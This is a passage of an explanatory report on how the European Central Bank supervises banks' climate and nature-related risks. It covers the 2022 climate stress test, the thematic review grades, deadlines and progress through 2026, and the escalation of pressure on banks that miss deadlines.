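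A bank can take this caution too far. The ECB's sample list has about 25 drivers. Assessing each one for five types of risk over three time periods takes about 375 judgements, and more if the bank distinguishes between regions or kinds of loan. If the bank marks most of these combinations as material, its board learns little about which to deal with first, and staff may spend their time documenting minor risks. A supervisor can guard against this by checking what the bank did after the assessment. If the bank listed floods as material but changed no limit, loan condition or stress test, and cannot explain why, the finding had no practical effect.

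### Physical and nature-related risks

Assessment remains weakest for physical risks and nature-related risks. Nature-related risks come from environmental damage other than climate change, such as water shortage, pollution or the loss of species. Elderson (2026) described the methods for measuring both as "still in their infancy" and the risks as "very likely being underestimated" in *Good practices for advancing climate and nature-related risk management*.

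Although nobody can measure these risks well, the ECB has reasons to think that banks' estimates are too low. Elderson noted that some banks look only at transition risk in certain portfolios and ignore physical risk, or the other way round, and a bank that leaves out a source of loss will usually arrive at too low a total. He also argued that the way several disasters can compound one another is not fully understood. This is a weaker reason to expect underestimates, because poor understanding can produce errors in both directions, though a model that treats each disaster separately will tend to miss the worst outcomes.

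Banks have a workable method for floods and wildfires, at least. The ECB describes a bank that estimates three things for each property. The hazard is how likely and how severe an event is at that location, estimated from weather records, satellite images and climate models. The vulnerability is how much damage an event, such as a metre of flooding, would do to that type of building. The exposure is the cost of rebuilding. Together they give an average annual loss, which the bank compares with past losses, insurance claims and surveys made after disasters. Because this comparison tests the model against the past climate, it only partly checks the model's figures for the 2040s. Most such methods also cover only sudden events and leave out slow changes such as rising seas.

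The bank's loss also differs from the cost of rebuilding a house, because if an insurer pays for the repairs, the borrower may never miss a payment. In the invented example, good insurance could make the difference between the €24 million and the €80 million. But insurance is often missing. Elderson cites estimates that insurers covered €4.5 billion of the €11 billion in losses from the 2024 floods in Valencia, and €13 billion of the €51 billion from the 2021 floods in the Ahr valley in Germany. Insurers can also withdraw, so a bank needs to know whether its borrowers are insured now and likely to stay insured.

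Banks seldom estimate how much they could lose from nature-related risks. According to the ECB, they mostly measure how sensitive their lending is to these risks. Many use ENCORE, a United Nations tool that links industries to the natural services they depend on, to work out what share of their loans goes to companies that rely heavily on such services. Others estimate how much harm their lending does to wildlife, for instance as the fraction of species that may disappear from an area. The same score can mean that 40% of species disappear from a square kilometre in one year, or 20% in two years. A bank cannot compare such a score with a threshold of €50 million. Some banks convert the harm into euros, but the result is the value of the damaged natural services, and most of that loss falls on others rather than the bank.

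A few banks have gone further by choosing a narrow question. One simulated a three-month cut in water supplies that halted production at companies in vulnerable areas, and calculated how the lost sales and higher costs would affect the companies' credit ratings. Another uses government databases to identify financed buildings that stand on wooden piles, which can rot, or on ground that may sink. Most nature-related scenarios so far concern water shortage and cover a fairly small part of the lending that banks consider sensitive.

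The broader measures let a bank rank its exposures and decide which to study first. Banks describe these measures as an intermediate step, but often they have not taken the next one. Elderson reported that most banks had assessed whether nature-related risks were material, but that around two-thirds did not yet systematically link the results to any action. Only a few had defined key indicators for these risks, and those that had often set no limit. A bank with an indicator but no limit can record each year that more of its lending depends on scarce water, and none of its rules will require it to respond.

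## How scenarios and stress tests produce numbers without a loss history

A bank can estimate what a carbon tax would cost it even if it has never lost money to one. It assumes that governments introduce the tax, works out the effect on the economy and then on its borrowers, and adds up the losses on loans that would go bad. The assumed future is called a scenario, and the calculation of losses is called a stress test. The method needs no record of past climate losses, but it requires an assumption wherever a lender would normally use its records.

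EU law requires the ECB to stress-test its banks every year, and in 2022 the ECB made climate risk the subject. Its *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) gives an unusually full account of how banks estimate their climate risk and how far they can trust the estimates.

### From a carbon price to a bad loan

The calculation starts with a path for emissions and policy. The ECB based its paths on those of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors that publishes shared climate scenarios. Modellers choose how far the planet will warm and when governments will act, and their models calculate the carbon price, a charge on each tonne of emissions, that would produce this result. The price represents climate policy of every kind, including bans and building standards. The ECB described its scenarios as hypothetical and did not assign them numerical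 probabilities.

Next, economic models turn the path into figures for output, unemployment, inflation and property prices. They estimate physical damage with a damage function, an equation that links warming to lost output. Economists usually derive this equation from the effects of past weather. The models also need assumptions about ordinary growth. The ECB's modellers assumed that population and productivity would keep growing and technology would keep improving, so the European economy grows in all three of their thirty-year scenarios, by 65% between 2021 and 2050 in the best case and by 57% in the worst.

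The third step divides the national result among industries and regions. In the ECB's three-year scenario, a sudden rise in the carbon price leaves the mining industry about 30% smaller than it would otherwise have been, while the whole economy still grows. For floods, the ECB sorted Europe's regions into four risk bands and assigned each band a fall in house prices, from 4% in the safest to 45% in the most exposed. The ECB assumed that every house in a region would lose the same percentage of its value, although it noted that flood risk can change within a few kilometres.

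The bank then estimates how many of its borrowers will default. Most banks in the test added the carbon price to their existing models, often as the only climate variable. These models link a company's finances to its chance of default, based on what the bank has observed in ordinary times. The bank has to assume that the link still holds when a carbon price weakens those finances. It must also decide how much of the extra cost companies can pass on to their customers.

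Finally, the bank multiplies the default probability by the loss given default and the amount outstanding, as it does for any loan. For this step it has to assume either that its loans will stay as they are today, which supervisors call a static balance sheet, or that it will move its lending elsewhere as conditions change, which they call a dynamic balance sheet.

Suppose a bank has lent €50 million to a cement maker that emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and earns a profit of €20 million a year. The bank puts the yearly probability of default at 1% and the loss given default at 40%, so its expected loss is €200,000. If the carbon price rises by €100 a tonne, the company's yearly costs rise by €10 million. If the company can pass half of this on to its customers, its profit falls to €15 million, and the bank's model might raise the default probability to 1.5% and the expected loss to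 €300,000. If it can pass on only a fifth, its profit falls to €12 million, and the model might raise the default probability to 2%. The bank might also assume that a cement plant would be hard to sell at that carbon price and raise the loss given default to 60%, which would bring the expected loss to €600,000. The same carbon price rise adds €100,000 to the expected loss in the first case and €400,000 in the second, and the bank can't judge which is closer from experience because it has no record of a carbon shock this large.

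Small differences early in the chain, such as where the boundary between two risk bands is drawn, can also decide whether there is any loss at all. A bank might hold a €150,000 mortgage on a house worth €200,000. The ECB assumed a 45% price fall in high-risk regions, which would reduce the house's value to €110,000 and lose the bank €40,000 if the borrower defaulted. In medium-risk regions it assumed a 19% fall, so the house would still be worth €162,000 and the bank would get its money back, leaving aside the costs of the sale.

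### How the ECB set up the 2022 test

The test was a constrained bottom-up exercise, meaning that banks calculated their own results using the ECB's method and scenarios. The ECB published the method in October 2021 and the scenarios in January 2022. From March to June it checked the banks' figures, compared them with those of similar banks, and put three rounds of questions to the banks.

The test had three modules. The first was a questionnaire on whether and how a bank stress-tests for climate risk, covering topics such as governance, data, internal capital and plans for improvement. In the second, banks reported how much they earned from 22 industries responsible for about 90% of Europe's direct greenhouse gas emissions. They also reported the emissions and revenue of their 15 largest corporate clients in each industry. In the third, banks projected their losses under the scenarios. According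 to the ECB's presentation of the results, 104 banks took part in the first two modules and 41 in the third. The ECB left the other banks out of the projections because it considered them less prepared.

| Scenario | Period | What happens | What banks projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly transition | 30 years | Policy tightens early and gradually; warming stays at 1.5°C | Losses on company loans and mortgages |
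| Disorderly transition | 30 years | No new policy until 2030, then abrupt action; warming stays below 2°C | The same |
| Hot house world | 30 years | No new policy; warming reaches about 3°C | The same |
| Short-term disorderly transition | 3 years | The carbon price jumps between 2022 and 2024 | The same, plus losses on bonds and shares |
| Drought and heat | 1 year | A heatwave makes workers less productive | Losses on company loans |
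| Flood | 1 year | Severe floods across Europe cause €100 billion of damage | Losses on mortgages and commercial property loans |

To build some of these scenarios, the ECB had to change when events happened. For the three-year scenario, it took the worst five years of carbon price rises from the NGFS's disorderly path and brought them forward to 2022–24. Much of the damage in a hot house world would come after 2050, when the projections end, so the ECB moved the damage of 2050–80 forward to 2040 and 2050. It also set both the flood and the heatwave on 1 January 2022, which let banks start from their year-end accounts, though it admitted that the date was unrealistic for a heatwave.

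These adjustments make sense if the aim is to find out what a bank would lose in such an event, but they also mean the results are not forecasts. The ECB acknowledged that severe floods across most of Europe at once are very unlikely, but it wanted a flood that would test banks in every country.

### What the €70 billion measures

The 41 banks projected combined losses of about €70 billion under the three short-term scenarios. Of this, €53 billion came from the jump in the carbon price and €17 billion from the flood and the heatwave. The carbon price shock caused additional loan losses over three years equal to about 0.73% of the relevant risk-weighted exposures. These losses exceeded 2% for oil refining, mining, mineral products such as cement, and land transport. In the flood scenario, medium- and high-risk regions accounted for 31% of the exposures and half of the losses.

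For comparison, the previous year's ordinary stress test projected credit and market losses of almost €400 billion at 50 banks, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*. The ECB warned against concluding that climate is a minor risk, and gave four reasons why the €70 billion "significantly understates the actual risk".

The first was that the scenarios contained no recession. In an ordinary stress test the economy shrinks for years, but here it grew by 7.4% over three years, compared with 10.5% without the shock. The second was that the banks' data and models were at an early stage and responded only weakly to climate. The third was that the ECB had made no adjustments of its own, because it regarded the test as a learning exercise. In ordinary tests it may overrule figures it finds too optimistic. The fourth was that the test covered only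 about a third of the 41 banks' exposures. Natixis' *ECB climate stress test unveils shortcomings in climate risk management* compares the test with a similar British exercise and points out that holdings of liquid assets were among the exposures left out.

Leaving out a recession and two-thirds of exposures made the total smaller, but how much smaller is unknown. Multiplying by three would be wrong, because the exposures that the ECB left out may be more or less sensitive to climate than the third it included. Poor data could push an estimate either way, but the ECB found that many banks' default estimates barely reacted to the shocks, which suggests that these estimates were too low.

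The phrase "actual risk" is harder to defend, because the ECB did not estimate how likely the three events are. A safer claim would have been that the figure understates what banks would lose in those events.

The ECB did not use the €70 billion to set capital. It declared beforehand that the test was not a "capital exercise" and used the findings only as qualitative evidence in its yearly review. Sustainable Investor reported that the ECB would consider adding a severe downturn to later climate tests.

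### Thirty-year projections that hardly moved

The long-term results were much less informative. Banks projected the lowest losses in the orderly transition, which the ECB presented as evidence for early policy action, but the differences were tiny. Projected loan losses were between roughly 0.15% and 0.2% of performing loans in every decade and every scenario, even though one scenario has early and steady climate policy and another has 3°C of warming and an economy 8% behind. The most likely explanation for such similar losses is that the models did not capture the differences between the scenarios.

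The ECB's detailed review of the models supports this reading. The ECB compared each industry's projected output with the default probabilities that banks assigned to it. Except for mining, banks gave similar default probabilities to industries with very different prospects. Losses given default also hardly changed in the hot house world scenario, although greater physical damage should reduce the value of property and factories as collateral. About 10% of the banks that made projections left climate out and relied on ordinary economic variables. Roughly another 10% were more advanced, modelling both the direct effect of carbon prices and the indirect effect of a weaker economy, and using actual data for their large clients.

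Banks told the ECB that they did not know how to connect a thirty-year scenario to a default probability, how to represent extreme weather, or how their customers' behaviour would change.

Another odd result of the dynamic balance sheet was that banks assumed they would cut lending to polluting industries most sharply in the hot house world, where governments never introduce new climate policy. For electricity and energy supply, they projected about half as much lending as in the orderly scenario. Slower economic growth was part of the reason. The cuts reduced the banks' projected losses, which for the seven most polluting industries fell below those in the disorderly transition. But each bank planned its cuts without accounting for the others'. One bank can leave an industry if others are willing to lend. If all of them try to leave at once, some will find no one to take over their loans,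 and the companies may default sooner because they cannot refinance.

The ECB acknowledged that the long-term figures were uncertain and asked readers to treat them as a "qualitative yardstick for the direction of travel". They may be unreliable even for that purpose, because some banks' losses did not differ meaningfully between scenarios.

### What the test revealed about the banks

The questionnaire and the data module produced firmer findings because they covered what banks already had or lacked. Of the 104 banks, 59% had not included climate risk in their stress-testing framework, and most of these expected to need one to three years to do so. In a 2021 survey, only about a quarter of banks had run any climate stress test or scenario analysis, and 13% had begun to make it part of their regular testing. The ECB thought the prospect of the 2022 exercise might have spurred banks to do more,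 though it cautioned that the two sets of questions differed.

About 40% of the 43 banks that had a framework ignored its results when they carried out their business strategy, and only 19% used them to decide on loans. At most of these banks, the department that built the framework also validated it, and at 40% internal audit did not review it.

The ECB also learned which facts the banks lacked. Only 14 of the 43 banks had detailed information on where their corporate clients' main factories were, and only 15 had their clients' climate strategies and targets. A bank that doesn't know a power company's strategy cannot tell whether the company is closing its coal plants or building more.

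Banks filled such gaps with proxies. The largest gaps in emissions data were in Scope 3, which covers emissions by a company's suppliers and customers and is usually the largest part of the total. Scope 3 estimates have to cover 15 elements, and banks and data providers estimated these in different ways. The ECB compared the answers of banks that shared large corporate clients and found widely different Scope 3 figures for the same company. For energy ratings, 65% of banks used proxies. Less than a quarter of the banks in the flood scenario took private insurance into account, and at half of those, the insurance covered more than 50% of the loss on the property.

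Comparing banks in this way lets a supervisor establish, without a loss history, that at least some of the figures must be wrong, though not which one is right. The exercise also let the ECB answer banks that called the task impossible, because in each area at least some banks had done it satisfactorily. For example, a few had obtained actual data for a third of their clients' Scope 3 emissions, while most relied almost entirely on estimates.

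The concentration of banks' business was also clearer. At the median bank, 65% of interest income from non-financial companies came from the 22 industries, which make up about 54% of the EU economy. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the largest shares came from property, construction and trade, which have low emissions relative to their revenue. The industries with the highest emissions relative to their revenue accounted for 21% of the income that banks reported from the 22.

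### The damage estimate that Nature retracted

Banks can improve their client data, but they have to take the earlier links of the chain largely on trust. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a new estimate of climate damage in *Nature*. They used 40 years of data on more than 1,600 regions to calculate that already unavoidable warming would leave world income 19% lower by the middle of the century than it would have been without climate change, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. The NGFS built the new damage function into the scenarios it released in November 2024, and its estimates of physical losses by 2050 became several times larger.

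In 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang reported that the data for Uzbekistan in the late 1990s contained implausible swings in output, which strongly affected the global estimate. When they left Uzbekistan out, the projected global loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Christof Schötz also objected that the method made the estimate look more certain than it was, because it treated neighbouring regions too much like independent evidence even though the same weather and national economy affect them together.

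The Potsdam researchers corrected the data, adjusted their method and estimated a loss of about 17% by mid-century, with a range of 6% to 31%. They considered the changes too large for an ordinary correction, and *Nature* published the retraction in December 2025.

The size of the change therefore depends on which estimates are compared. The Potsdam researchers' central estimate for mid-century fell by only two percentage points, but the range around it widened from 18 points to 25. When their critics removed one country from the data, the critics' estimate for 2100 fell by almost two-thirds. Both comparisons suggest that a bank should not have treated the 19% as a settled input, though neither suggests that climate damage is negligible.

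The €70 billion does not depend on this estimate, because the ECB's 2022 test used NGFS scenarios from June 2021. But a bank that took its physical losses from the November 2024 scenarios would have carried the error into its own figures, with little chance of noticing, since most of its checks concern its own loans. Shared scenarios let supervisors compare banks, but one mistake in them can affect many banks in the same direction. Nobody can yet compare the estimate with what happens by 2050, but outsiders found the error because they could rerun the analysis.

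### False precision

In *Finance, climate-change and radical uncertainty* (2021), Hugues Chenet, Josh Ryan-Collins and Frank van Lerven argued that better data will not solve the problem, because climate-related financial risks involve radical uncertainty, in which no one can list all the outcomes or give them probabilities. In their view, supervisors who concentrate on measuring and disclosing the risks may wait for precision that will never come, while the risks grow. They proposed that financial authorities take a precautionary approach and act against clearly harmful lending before they can calculate the losses.

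The ECB's test gives these critics considerable evidence. Banks reported losses for the 2040s in hundredths of a percentage point, even though the emissions figures they used differed widely for the same company. Even the hot house world scenario had the economy growing steadily, with no point at which an ice sheet collapses, harvests fail in several countries at once, or insurers stop covering a coast. Banks need capital most for the worst outcomes, which are also the ones modellers find hardest to include. A low figure from such a model can do harm if a board takes it as a reason to stop worrying.

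The usual reply is that the exercise was worth doing because banks learned from it. The ECB called it a joint learning exercise and told readers to treat the figures with caution. A bank that tries to calculate its flood losses may discover that it doesn't know where its clients' factories are, and it can then ask them. Many banks might not have discovered this without a deadline and a form to fill in.

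This reply is convincing for the questionnaire, the data module and, to some extent, the short-term scenarios, where banks could adapt tools they understood. It is weaker for the thirty-year projections. Those did show that the models were insensitive to climate, but the ECB could have found this without a loss figure for every decade to 2050, by giving banks a few sample companies and asking how each one's default probability would change. And if the purpose is to build capability, a supervisor should care whether banks use it. In 2022, most did not use it when they granted loans.

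A supervisor that acts before it can measure the risk, as the critics propose, still has to decide which lending is harmful and how strongly to discourage it, and those decisions also depend on some view of future losses. Even scenarios with poor numbers can help, by showing which borrowers, such as coal mines, do badly whether the transition comes early or late.

Supervisors must also decide how far ahead to look. Ignazio Angeloni and Stijn Claessens observe in *Slow-Burning Risks* that banks' business plans and EU-wide stress tests typically cover three years. They propose adding a fifth chapter to the ECB's yearly review for risks that build up slowly, setting out the threats to a bank, their possible impact and the remedies. This would give long-term analysis a regular place in supervision without relying on a single projected loss. Supervisors would still have to act on it, and Angeloni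 and Claessens point out that supervisors have little incentive to do so, because people rarely notice when they prevent a loss but punish them severely when one occurs.

### Resilience to surprise

The ECB's position has moved some way towards the critics. On 14 October 2026 Elderson gave a speech, *Ensuring resilience in the face of uncertainty*, at a conference of the ECB and the Bank of England. As Bentzien reported in *EZB/Elderson*, he said that climate change appeared to be moving faster than many models implied. He also said that models could not capture every interaction, tipping point and sudden acceleration, including those nobody has yet identified, which he called "unknown unknowns". He argued that banks could not rely on scenarios and risk models alone to deal with these, and also had to become resilient to surprise.

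Elderson meant, first, that banks should keep reserves that are useful whatever happens. Capital absorbs losses from any cause, and a bank with plenty of cash can meet withdrawals after a flood or a cyberattack. He also included spare operational capacity and the freedom to change strategy. A bank with many short-term loans, for example, can leave a region faster than one with thirty-year loans.

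He also wanted banks to have a well-developed "reaction function", a settled way of responding when conditions change. Staff might overrule a model that no longer fits the facts, tighten the terms of new loans, raise prices, lower a limit or reduce a portfolio. Banks should also consider investment in limiting climate change and adapting to it, and how far insurance would protect them, given that governments have less money than before to act as insurer of last resort.

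Elderson still wanted banks to model risks. He complained in the same speech that few banks' internal capital assessments covered all the climate and nature risks the banks considered material. But he also wanted scenarios to be used to test regularly whether a bank's management could decide quickly when the risks changed. A scenario does not have to be accurate for this purpose. A supervisor could tell a bank that the main insurer in a coastal region has just withdrawn, and then see who learns of it, how soon the bank can list the affected mortgages, and whether anyone has the authority to stop new lending there.

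The weakness of the argument for resilience is that it doesn't establish how much capital is enough. More capital always makes a bank safer against surprises, but it also costs money. If the danger is truly unknown, no model can calculate the right amount, so the supervisor has to choose it by judgement and defend that choice to the bank.

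## What the reviews found between 2021 and 2026

The ECB could not tell whether most banks' estimates of climate losses were right, but it could check how banks had made them and whether anyone used them. It graded banks on this in 2021 and 2022, then set three deadlines and followed up on them. The grades improved quickly, but it is much harder to establish whether the banks also became safer.

### Judging practice without a reliable number

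A supervisor can tell that a bank with no limits on its material climate risks falls short of the published expectations, even without knowing how much a flood would cost the bank.

A supervisor can also compare banks. Suppose three banks lend against houses in the same valley. The first tells its supervisor that it cannot assess flood risk because it has no data. The second has matched the addresses of its mortgaged houses with a public flood map. The third has done the same and also asks for proof of insurance before it lends in the areas with the highest flood risk. The supervisor still does not know what a flood would cost any of them, but it can ask the first bank why it does not use the map that the other two use.

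Either comparison would be weak alone. The expectations are broad, so supervisors need real cases to decide whether, say, a climate report to the board is detailed enough. But if they only compared banks with one another, poor practice would look normal whenever every bank did badly. In 2021 the ECB found that nearly all of them did.

### The 2021 self-assessment

In early 2021 the ECB asked the banks it supervises to compare their own practices with the guide and to send in plans for closing the gaps. Of the 107 significant banks in the 2022 review, 102 had taken part. Supervisors assessed the answers and plans, and told the banks the outcome in the third quarter of 2021. They looked mainly at whether a bank had a practice and how good it was, and less at how much of the bank's business it covered.

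No bank came close to meeting all the expectations, and as many as half had made little or no meaningful progress. Fewer than a fifth had put climate indicators into their risk appetite statements. Fewer than 15% had properly included climate and environmental risks in their formal risk reports to the board. Few banks had practices that discernibly changed their strategy or risks. The plans for improvement varied widely in quality.

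The weakness of a self-assessment is that a bank can expect fewer questions if it describes its own work generously. Supervisors could challenge the answers, but a bank can describe a policy accurately and still not follow it. The ECB designed its next review to check whether banks followed their policies.

### The 2022 thematic review

A thematic review examines one subject across many banks. The 2022 review covered 186 banks with combined assets of €25 trillion. Of these, 107 were significant banks, which the ECB supervised directly, and 79 were smaller banks under national supervisors in eight countries. All 107 significant banks had to answer questions on their materiality assessment, strategy, governance and general risk management. Depending on each bank's size and business, supervisors also examined credit risk at 94 banks, operational risk at 50 and market risk at 19. The ECB investigated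 30 areas in total but left out stress tests and disclosure, which it examined separately that year.

This time supervisors checked banks' answers against their documents and the files of individual clients, and graded the practices in three ways.

| What supervisors graded | Question | Grades, from worst to best | Result for the 107 significant banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Does the practice exist, and is it good enough? | Red flag, basic, emerging, leading | Over 85% had at least basic practices in most areas |
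| Comprehensiveness | Does it cover all the business and risks that matter? | Not comprehensive, major gaps, minor gaps, comprehensive | No bank covered everything |
| Effectiveness | Does the bank apply it? | Not, partially, mostly, fully effective | 20%, 34%, 33% and 13% |

A bank with basic practices had typically mapped its exposures, made someone responsible for climate risk, chosen a few indicators and described in words how it would reduce some of the risk. Around two-thirds of banks now had climate indicators in their risk appetite statement, and about the same share gave their board at least some climate information. The ECB cautioned that the two years' grades were only roughly comparable because its method had changed. Still, these increases are probably too large for the new method to explain all of them.

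Fewer than 10% of banks used information detailed and forward-looking enough for the ECB. One bank found it had less than 30% of the data it needed for its first risk measures and about 10% of the client information it needed, such as emissions.

The results for comprehensiveness were worse. The ECB found blind spots at 96% of banks, and in 60% of those cases it considered the gaps major. It gave the example of a mortgage lender that manages transition risk only for its small portfolio of company loans, which leaves out most of its lending, however advanced its methods are. Many banks also looked at too short a period. For credit risk, about a third considered both the next five years and the longer term, but only about one in ten did so for risks such as market and operational risk.

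At just over half the banks, practices were ineffective or only partly effective. Staff had declared relevant clients out of scope, ignored available climate information in lending decisions, or failed to apply a policy to large parts of the portfolio. Some banks used outside estimates of buildings' energy ratings in their scenario analysis even though they had the actual certificates on file.

Even when banks followed their policies, the policies often required little of them. About three-quarters had climate-related performance indicators, but only around 14% had a process for taking corrective action when they missed a target. Some banks set limits well above what they were already lending. A bank with €600 million of loans to coal companies could, for example, report a limit of €1 billion and still lend them another €400 million. Nine in ten banks had defined climate tasks for their business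 and risk departments, but fewer than 5% systematically checked whether they had the staff and money to carry them out.

The review also checked whether banks had done what they promised. Supervisors judged progress on the 2021 plans to be substantial at 29% of banks, limited at 64% and immaterial at 7%. In a fifth of cases, banks admitted that they had not completed actions their own boards had approved. Around 10% of banks had made no material progress in a year. These banks had started from a weak position and either failed to finish their planned work or disregarded the ECB's feedback from 2021. Most of them still had not clearly assigned responsibility for climate risk.

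Each significant bank received a letter listing its shortcomings, more than 25 on average, or around 2,700 across the 107 banks. Banks have complained that the ECB's supervision in general produces so many findings that they cannot tell which to fix first. Elderson called this criticism partly fair in February 2026. The ECB now sorts its findings into four categories and does not actively pursue those in the two least serious. Climate findings are especially hard to rank because a supervisor who cannot estimate what each gap might cost has no common scale for comparing, say, a missing flood map with an internal audit department that never looks at climate.

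### Three deadlines

On 2 November 2022 the ECB (2022) announced the results and its three deadlines. The materiality assessment was due by March 2023, the work on strategy, governance and risk management by the end of 2023, and all the remaining expectations, including those on stress tests and internal capital, by the end of 2024.

These were the latest deadlines for most banks. Within these limits, the ECB gave each bank a deadline for every shortcoming listed in its letter. If the bank's own plan dealt with the problem within a reasonable time, supervisors accepted the bank's date. Otherwise, they set one after comparing the plans of all the banks.

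Nobody could calculate how soon a bank had to be ready for a flood or a carbon tax, so the ECB relied on what banks thought they could manage. In more than 80% of cases, banks intended to finish their planned actions by the end of 2023, a year before the final deadline. This made it hard for a bank to argue that the ECB was asking for the impossible. The ECB also made improvements legally binding for more than 30 banks with severe weaknesses.

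### Progress by 2026

After the first deadline, the ECB found that about one bank in five had an inadequate materiality assessment. It issued 22 formal decisions, and all but two of the banks then delivered within the extra time it gave them. By February 2026, Elderson thought the banks could "by and large" manage both physical and transition risks. He said they had invested more and hired more people, and more than 90% of them now considered the risks material.

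Other official statements from early 2026 are similar. On 16 January the ECB announced that it had completed its climate and nature plan for 2024–25 and that banks were "now better able to assess" these risks. On 28 January, Elderson (2026), in *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*, told the European Parliament that banks had made notable progress. He added that the damage from physical risks would grow if governments and companies did too little to limit climate change and adapt to it. These general verdicts are harder to test than the 2022 grades.

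Much of the work appears to be unfinished. Every bank was supposed to meet all the expectations by the end of 2024, but according to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the ECB's plans for 2026–28 include following up on shortcomings that banks had still not fixed after the 2022 stress test and thematic review.

According to Bentzien, Elderson said in October 2026 that only 15% of internal capital assessments covered all the climate and nature risks that the bank itself considered material. The deadline for banks to include these risks had passed almost two years earlier.

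The 15% may make the banks look worse than they are. Suppose a bank recognises three material risks and covers all three in its capital assessment. A few years later, after studying its lending more closely, it recognises seven and covers five. It now covers more risks than before, but it has dropped out of the 15%. Since the share of banks that recognise material risks has risen a great deal, this probably explains some of the shortfall. Even so, a bank's capital assessment is incomplete if it leaves out a risk the bank itself calls material. The 15% is also a reason to be cautious about the 90%, because recognising a risk commits a bank to less than setting capital aside for it.

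Climate remains part of the ECB's first priority for 2027–29, which is to strengthen banks against geopolitical and economic shocks. According to *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (ABC Color, 2026), which covered the announcement of 19 November 2026, the ECB thinks banks still struggle to build climate and nature risks into their risk management and their planning for a low-carbon economy. It will carry out a thematic review of this planning in 2027. It also warned that the effects of climate risk will take time to appear in banks' accounts.

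Other risks have moved up the agenda. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, presented the year's results and the new priorities to a committee of the European Parliament on 1 December 2026. Politis' *ΕΚΤ*, a Cypriot newspaper report on the hearing, covers geopolitics, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence, and includes no remarks on climate. According to the report, more than 90% of banks use AI.

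Buch also told the committee that in July 2026 the ECB had asked banks to submit, by the end of October, action plans against cyberattacks that use AI. In 2021 it had similarly asked banks for climate risk plans, before anyone could measure that risk well. The cyber plans, though, address a threat that already causes losses, and Buch said attacks had become considerably more frequent and intense over the past year.

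### Whether better grades mean safer banks

The ECB wrote the expectations, designed the grades, applied them and then reported on the progress. It has an interest in showing that its programme worked, and strict grades at the start would have made later progress look larger. Its report on the 2022 review gave results for each bank without naming the banks, so outsiders cannot compare a bank's grades with its lending. National supervisors helped with the grading, but they belong to the same system of supervision and are not an independent check. But the ECB has also published results that reflect poorly on its programme, including the 15%, which it would probably not have done if it only wanted to advertise success.

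The larger problem is that a bank can improve its documents without reducing its risk. The bank with €600 million of coal loans might appoint a responsible director, report its coal lending to the board every quarter and adopt its €1 billion limit. Its grade for soundness would probably rise, but unless it also changed the loans, it would lose just as much when coal companies failed. The ECB's grade for effectiveness partly guards against this, because supervisors look at client files. But that grade measures whether a bank follows its own policy, so a bank can do well on it by following a weak one.

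Better practices can be useful even before they change any loans. A bank that knows which of its borrowers depend on coal can act within weeks when a government announces an early end to coal power, because it doesn't have to identify them first. This benefit appears only when something goes wrong, so comparing the bank's lending before and after the review doesn't show it.

To show that supervision had reduced risk, the ECB would need different evidence, such as less lending against uninsured property in flood zones, or higher interest rates for borrowers with no plan for a carbon price. It would also need to rule out other causes, because investors and new disclosure rules were pushing banks in the same direction during these years.

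The ECB did not directly supervise the smaller banks in the 2022 review, so they offer a rough comparison. About half had a basic materiality assessment, compared with more than 90% of the significant banks. National supervisors examined risk management at some of the smaller banks, and roughly half of those had nothing in place. This is consistent with the ECB's view that its pressure made a difference, but it is weak evidence because smaller banks also have fewer specialists and less contact with large investors, and the 79 in the review were not a random sample.

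Supervisors can eventually compare their judgement of ordinary economic risks with what happens. According to Politis, Buch cited an internal ECB analysis which found that disruptions to the price and supply of oil could take about a year to appear in banks' accounts, as companies become more likely to default. A supervisor who gave a bank a good grade for managing such a risk can therefore find out fairly soon whether the grade was right. Some floods will provide similar evidence about physical risk, one region at a time. The ECB cannot check its grades against a disorderly transition in the 2030s until one happens, and by then the banks, their loans and the methods it graded will all have changed.

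### The argument from peers

The grades more convincingly support the conclusion the ECB had drawn from its stress test, that the work must be possible because some banks were already doing it. In 25 of the 30 areas it investigated in 2022, the ECB found at least one bank with a leading practice. These 25 included areas that banks had found especially difficult, such as managing climate data, reflecting climate risk in borrowers' ratings and pricing loans. A quarter of the significant banks had a leading practice in at least one area.

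The review also found that many smaller banks had developed advanced practices, some of them ahead of larger banks, which weakened the argument that only the largest banks could afford such work. Smaller banks scored lower on average, but their results varied widely. They were generally better than larger banks at covering all the business and risks that mattered to them, probably because they had fewer kinds of business.

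Copying a peer can be harder than this suggests. A bank in a country with a public register of energy certificates can get data that a bank elsewhere has to request from each borrower. A bank that lends mainly to large listed companies can read their climate plans, while one that lends to family firms may find that no such plans exist. The practices were also scattered across many banks, and no bank had practices that covered every material risk. The review therefore did not establish that one bank could meet all the expectations at once, whether by 2024 or later.

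A leading practice also does not have to produce an accurate estimate. Banks and their critics have made two different claims about what is impossible. One is that banks cannot get the data, assign the responsibilities or build climate into their decisions, and the leading banks disproved most of this by doing it. The other is that nobody can yet produce a reliable figure for the losses, which was the German banking associations' main objection. That objection still stands, because the ECB awarded its best grade for detailed data, forward-looking methods and their use in decisions, and did not have the loss records to test the resulting figures.

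If banks respond to peer comparison by adopting the same methods, they may also share the same errors, for example by all taking their estimates of physical losses from one mistaken study. Supervisors who look only for banks that differ from the rest will miss these errors, as well as risks that most banks ignore. In 2022 only 37% of banks considered biodiversity loss and changes in land use when they assessed credit risk, and even fewer did so for other types of risk. The ECB could still count it as a gap when a bank left these out, because it also compared banks with its own list of risk drivers.

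## From missed deadline to daily penalty

A bank that learns it is behind its peers may still do nothing. When banks missed the ECB's climate deadlines, the ECB increased the pressure in steps, as it does for other weaknesses. Most of the banks complied before the last step, and two had to pay a penalty for each day they were late.

### The steps before a penalty

Supervisors call the first step dialogue. A bank's Joint Supervisory Team tells the managers what it thinks is missing, and the managers explain what they plan to do about it and by when. Nothing the team says at this stage is a legal order.

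The second step is a letter, like the ones the ECB sent after its 2022 review. These letters were not binding either, but a bank that later fell short could hardly claim that it had misunderstood what the ECB wanted.

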